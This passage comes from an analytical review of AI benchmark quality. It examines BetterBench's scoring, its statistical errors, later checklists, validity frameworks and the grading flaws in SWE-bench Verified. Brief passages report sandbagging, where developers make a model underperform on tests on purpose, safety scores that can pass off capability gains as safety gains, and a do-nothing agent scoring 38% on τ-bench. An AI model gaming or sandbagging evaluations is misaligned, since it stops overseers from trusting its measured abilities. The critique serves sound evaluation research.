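Each model's score varies by three points between runs. B would have led by two points if both developers had published only their first run, and A would have led by two if they had published only their second. The averages differ by just 0.2 points, so there is no good reason to prefer either model based on these data. But if B had scored between 76 and 79 every time, its lowest result would have been above A's highest, and the lead would almost certainly be real.

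Reuel and colleagues recommend that developers rerun the evaluation with different random seeds or temperatures and report the average and the variance. A user can then compare the gap between two models' scores with how much each model's score varies between runs.

Real scores can be at least as noisy as the invented ones. Epoch AI put the standard error of its own GPQA runs at around 2–3% in an analysis of the results that companies report for their own models. If two models each have a standard error of 2.5 points and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. A lead would need to be about seven points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models question by question can detect smaller leads, because both answer the same questions, but it requires their individual answers as well as their total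 scores.

Repeated runs don't capture all the uncertainty in a benchmark's scores, because its questions are only a sample of those its makers could have asked. A different sample would have produced somewhat different scores. BetterBench's rubric overlooks this when a benchmark's results never vary between runs, since the benchmark can earn all 15 points just by stating that it is deterministic. A deterministic test with 50 questions could earn all 15, even though a single question would shift its score by two percentage points.

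### What the maintenance score reflects

The average maintenance score of 9.6 is almost what BetterBench calls "reasonably good", but it is less reassuring than it looks because it is based on three proxies: recent activity in the code, replies to users' messages on GitHub, and a named contact.

Of the three criteria, a contact person is by far the easiest to provide. A corresponding author on the paper is enough for 15 points, even if that person has since changed jobs. If all 24 benchmarks scored 15 here, an average of 9.6 would mean that the other two criteria averaged (3 × 9.6 − 15) / 2, or 6.9. A benchmark with a corresponding author, no open messages and code that nobody has updated for years would average 10 and count as reasonably good.

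The criterion on code also has no score for developers who update the main files but have no build check. Developers earn 15 points for updating those files within a year and passing a build check, and 10 for updating them and failing the check. Only 3 of the 24 benchmarks have build checks, so the missing case must have been common, but the paper doesn't explain how reviewers scored it.

MMLU, GSM8k, TruthfulQA and BOLD, all from 2020 to 2022, ranked lowest for maintenance. TruthfulQA ranked first for documentation, so its developers seem to have documented it carefully and then stopped maintaining it. Some of these benchmarks may also have lost points for feedback because they are heavily used. A year without code changes may do little harm to a fixed set of questions. Unanswered reports of wrong answers would be much worse, but the maintenance score doesn't separate the two.

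### Whether well-designed benchmarks are also more usable

Benchmarks with higher design scores tended to have higher usability scores. Reuel and colleagues measured this with the Pearson correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong if the two scores were actually uncorrelated.

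| Group | Online version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| FM | r = 0.730, p = 0.001 | r = 0.721, p = 0.001 |
| Non-FM | r = 0.477, p = 0.279 | r = 0.318, p = 0.487 |
| All | r = 0.693, p < 0.001 | r = 0.655, p = 0.001 |

The correlation is significant for FM benchmarks and for all 24 together, but not for non-FM benchmarks alone. (In the policy brief, Reuel and colleagues call it significant for both groups, which contradicts their own table.)

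The p-value for non-FM benchmarks also doesn't match the size of the group. The standard test converts r into a statistic t that depends on the number of benchmarks, n:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

The published p-value of 0.279 for r = 0.477 fits seven non-FM benchmarks rather than eight. With seven, t is 0.477 × √(5 / 0.772) = 1.21, which gives the published value. With eight, t is 0.477 × √(6 / 0.772) = 1.33, which gives p = 0.232. The conference version's p-value of 0.487 also fits seven benchmarks, while eight would give 0.443. The most likely explanation is that the calculation left out one benchmark, but this is inferred from the printed numbers. The correlation is not significant with either seven or eight benchmarks.

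With only eight non-FM benchmarks, the correlation of 0.477 between design and usability is too imprecise to show whether the two are related. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.9, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. The difference between the FM and non-FM correlations could also easily be due to chance.

Even for FM benchmarks, the correlation is hard to interpret. Careful teams may do everything better, so improving a benchmark's design would not necessarily make it more usable. Some of the correlation probably comes from overlap between the criteria. One design criterion is whether developers describe how the tested ability translates into tasks, and one documentation criterion is whether they give the rationale for those tasks, so a single good paragraph can raise both scores. The same reviewers may have scored both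 a benchmark's design and its usability, and a good impression of one could have influenced the score for the other.

The pattern has clear exceptions. HumanEval came fourth in design but 18th in implementation and 19th in maintenance. SafeBench came third in design but 16th in both implementation and documentation. When choosing a benchmark to run, it therefore helps to check its usability separately, even if its design score is high.

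## The policy brief, the reception and later work on validity, 2024 to 2026

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published a policy brief on 11 December 2024 in which Reuel and colleagues advised governments based on their findings. They asked policymakers to state in guidance documents that benchmarks vary in quality, and to urge developers to be open about the quality of their evaluations. They also said official guidance should recommend easy improvements, such as documenting code and naming a contact person. They wanted governments to encourage research on saturation, contamination, construct validity and the standardisation of reporting.

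This is milder than what the same authors wrote for researchers. In the paper, Reuel and colleagues named three possible routes to standard reporting: publication of results by independent bodies, incentives such as government contracts, and mandatory reporting under AI legislation. The brief omits all three, though two are plainly matters for government. It treats standardisation as a subject for research, although they had written in the paper that the issue "does not depend on further research".

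The brief differs from the paper on MMLU's score, the number of criteria and the non-FM correlation. These differences would hardly change a policymaker's decision, but the brief's stronger wording might. BetterBench warned that the UK's Inspect library could "potentially" produce misleading evaluations, while the brief states, without new evidence, that policymakers "often rely on conflicting and even misleading evaluations". The brief also lists poor construct validity as an open problem but doesn't mention that the scores exclude it, so a reader could easily take GPQA's high score as an assurance that GPQA measures scientific ability.

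### Press and official reception

In Tech Brew's March 2025 article *Some researchers are rethinking how to measure AI intelligence*, Reuel blamed inertia for developers' continued use of old benchmarks. A team that already has a working version of a test has little reason to switch, because getting a new one to run can take months and a lot of computing power. MMLU ranked 20th of 24 for implementation, but libraries such as Inspect already run it, so a better benchmark with awkward code starts at a disadvantage.

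Tech Brew also interviewed Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wolf complained that benchmarks measure whether models give good answers but not whether they ask good questions. Better code and documentation would not fix this.

The European review of benchmark criticism, which appeared in February 2025, raised many of the same faults as BetterBench, including thin documentation, contamination and noise. But Eriksson and colleagues also described problems that a carefully built benchmark can still have. Developers can make a model underperform on a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Some safety benchmarks correlate so strongly with general capability that a developer could pass off an ordinary gain in capability as a gain in safety. A policy follow-up presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, *AI Benchmarks*, concludes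 that benchmarking "may be ill-suited to provide the assurances required by policymakers". Reuel and colleagues were more hopeful, since their advice assumes that better benchmarks would make official reliance on them reasonable. (The European reviewers state that their views are not an official position of the Commission.)

Inspect Evals, the UK institute's public collection of tests, has a guide for contributors called *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*. The guide covers several of the same topics as BetterBench, such as licences, contamination, repeated runs and statistical significance, but doesn't mention BetterBench. The standard it names is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) set out for tests of AI agents. Four of the checklist's authors worked at the institute, so the choice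 is not surprising.

### Checklists for code, medicine and risk

Reuel (2025) said in a talk published in December 2025, *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, that benchmark creators had widely adopted the BetterBench checklist, but gave no figures. The checklist's influence is easier to trace in later checklists for particular fields.

Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility*, drew on BetterBench for How2Bench, a 55-item checklist for code benchmarks. They mark each item as optional, important or highly important, which avoids giving a licence the same weight as access to the test data. They then surveyed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. About 80% had not dealt with contamination, and 66% had run their evaluation only once. Some 85% lacked a reliable way of judging answers, such as a set of tests that exercises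 most of the code. (Some percentages seem to come from an earlier stage of the survey. The paper says that 409 benchmarks, or 71.5%, use Python, which is correct for a total of 572 but not for 672.)

In the survey, the number of new code benchmarks with manual quality checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025. But researchers published so many benchmarks that the number of flawed ones also grew, and the survey can't show whether any checklist caused the increase in checks. Cao and colleagues also questioned 49 people, all of whom saw a need for a checklist. More than 40% had not known that the experimental set-up could affect reproducibility. This partly supports the BetterBench paper's assumption that developers build poor benchmarks because they don't know what a good one requires.

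In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) combined ideas from BetterBench and How2Bench into MedCheck, a framework for assessing medical benchmarks. Like BetterBench, it has 46 criteria, but they are specific to medicine, and one of its five phases requires evidence of validity. Of 56 medical benchmarks, 49 failed to address contamination and 28 did not follow any formal medical standard, such as the International Classification of Diseases. A language model proposed the first scores, and three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics corrected them. The reviewers may have leaned towards the model's scores. They also had to score validity, which BetterBench had left out on the grounds that judging it would take experts in the field.

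Reuel also co-wrote a study that challenges BetterBench's approach. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well a benchmark guards against misleading people who have decisions to make. The study examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 countermeasures. The risk of each failure is its severity, between 0 and 1, multiplied by its likelihood, which starts at 1, and a benchmark earns points for the risk it removes.

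For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it. The researchers give this failure a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts its likelihood from 1 to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gets the difference, 0.56 points. This method gives serious failures more weight than trivial ones, although the severities and likelihoods are expert guesses.

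The results, on a scale from 0 to 100, give a different picture of MMLU and GPQA from BetterBench's:

| Dimension | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (freedom from bias) | 36 | 70 |
| Intelligibility (whether users understand the results) | 39 | 60 |
| Comprehensiveness (coverage of the stated scope) | 50 | 42 |
| Consistency (low random variation) | 62 | 36 |
| Longevity (staying reliable over time) | 11 | 5 |
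| Mean | 40 | 43 |

GPQA's large lead almost disappears. Both tests do badly on longevity because anyone can download their questions, yet BetterBench rewards making questions public. Researchers need open data to check each other's work, but a company choosing a model is better off with questions that developers have never seen.

McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between their scores and BetterBench's, and concluded that the two sets of scores may be independent. This result is weak evidence of independence, because the studies share only about 14 benchmarks, and with so few, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.53 to be statistically significant.

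They also reported how closely their reviewers agreed, which BetterBench did not. Five of them separately scored one benchmark, BBQ, and their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Informed reviewers using the same list can evidently disagree quite often about what a benchmark's documents show.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

The review by Bean and colleagues is the largest study of construct validity in this field. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for those about benchmarks and language models. A language model removed clearly irrelevant papers, then 29 experts went through the rest and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and metric, and what its makers claimed.

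Of the papers, 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions covered contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In BetterBench's smaller sample, 10 of 24 benchmarks had repeated runs or some measure of uncertainty. This share may be higher because the popular benchmarks in that sample were better than average, or because BetterBench's standard was easier to meet.

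The choice of questions was another common weakness. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on readily available data. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A benchmark could fully document its use of AIME and still have this flaw.

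Like BetterBench, the review mostly records what papers report. A paper counts towards the 53.4% if it presents evidence of validity, even if the evidence is weak. Agreement between reviewers was only moderate, at 0.52 on a sample of 46 papers that two people reviewed.

GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the review used as its worked example, shows how much a benchmark's validity can differ from the quality of its construction. It came 22nd for design in BetterBench, but Bean and colleagues judged it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, because its makers had stated clearly what they were testing and had written varied questions from scratch. They criticised it for lacking a canary string, a hidden set of questions and an analysis of errors. Their main doubt about its validity was whether a good score in school maths is evidence of logical reasoning in general.

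Safety benchmarks have a similar problem. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. To show what a pass rate can hide, they multiplied the share of harmful test requests that a model failed to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations:

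estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. Requests about self-harm made up 0.05% of real conversations, and those for sexual content made up 5.93%. The formula gives exposures of about 0.001% for self-harm and 0.9% for sexual content, a roughly 800-fold difference, although the refusal rates are only 13 points apart. The paper prints a lower exposure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its inputs. The estimate assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test requests, and it ignores how serious each harm is.

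### GPQA and the claims people attach to it

In September 2025, HAI published a second brief, *Validating Claims About AI*, in which Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that validity depends on both the benchmark and the claim someone makes from a score. They propose that readers first decide whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy in arithmetic, or an abstract quality, such as intelligence. Readers would then state the claim precisely and check whether the evidence supports it.

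The evidence can fall short in five ways. A test may leave out important parts of the subject (content validity), give results that don't match an established measure (criterion validity) or measure something other than the intended ability (construct validity). Its results may not carry over to other settings (external validity), or people may use them in ways that cause harm (consequential validity).

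The authors applied this to GPQA's 448 questions and call their ratings subjective.

| Claim based on a high score | Support from GPQA | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Good | Clearer guidance on interpreting the score |
| The model can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields | Partial | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
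| The model has general reasoning ability | Weak | More kinds of reasoning, comparison with established tests, and tasks outside science |

If this is right, BetterBench could not have dealt with validity by adding a 47th criterion, because GPQA would need a different score for each claim.

In the talk, Reuel gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had just launched with a GPQA score of 87% under the label "graduate-level reasoning". One user might conclude that the model can help with high school homework, another that it can write a research paper. Reuel considered the label far too broad, because GPQA covers three subjects and its multiple-choice format doesn't necessarily test reasoning.

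GPQA scores only the final choice, so a correct answer could come from a sound argument, a good guess or a remembered fact. Arguably, though, questions this hard are difficult to answer without reasoning unless the model has memorised them. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest gathering data that could help settle the matter, by checking whether GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams and with later performance in scientific work. They also want policymakers to require developers to state which claims their evaluations support, and why, before an AI system enters a critical field such as healthcare. This is considerably firmer than the advice in the 2024 brief.

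### SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also mislead by marking answers wrongly. This is a particular risk in tests of AI agents, where the grader has to assess a finished piece of work rather than a multiple-choice answer. Zhu and colleagues examined ten such benchmarks and found grading flaws in seven. They also found that seven of the ten had tasks a model could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. In the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer service, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the right response is to change nothing. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38%, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

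SWE-bench Verified is a prominent example of faulty grading. It contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created this version using human checks to remove impossible tasks from the original SWE-bench.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether this was due to the models or the problems. It audited 27.6% of the problems, choosing ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in models' training data. The research group Epoch AI now labels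 the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. A pass is therefore poor evidence that a model can do a maintainer's job. The rejections don't prove that the changes were wrong, because maintainers can reject working code for its style.

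SWE-bench Verified was not among BetterBench's 24 benchmarks, but several of the criteria are relevant:

- **Validated automatic evaluation** is the closest match. However, people had already checked the tests, so the benchmark would probably have scored well.
- **Metric floors and ceilings** might have helped. Anyone trying to establish the highest achievable score would have had to ask whether every correct solution could pass.
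- **Safeguards against contamination** would have done little. The problems and their solutions were already public on GitHub, and a canary string in the benchmark's own files would not have removed those copies from training data.
- **A maintained feedback channel** could have brought the faults to light, but only after users had run into them.

The newer checklists would not clearly have done better. How2Bench has an item on how much of the code the tests exercise, which catches tests that check too little but not tests that require one particular solution. Zhu and colleagues come closer with an item on inspecting unusual results, such as easy tasks that agents keep failing. OpenAI found the faults similarly, by looking at what strong models got wrong. For some faults, a checklist at launch may be less useful than another audit once models have improved.

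### Whether the "living" repository has grown

The BetterBench website was supposed to keep up with such changes. In September 2026, its home page still referred to 24 benchmarks and invited visitors to meet the team at the 2024 conference in Vancouver.

The figure on the home page describes the original study, so more assessments may have been added since. The assessments are in a separate BetterBench database, which gives each benchmark design and usability scores and an overall rating of one to three stars. The database's introduction says it will be updated "over time" but gives neither a total nor the date of the last change, so it is unclear whether the database has grown. The home page has clearly gone without basic upkeep.
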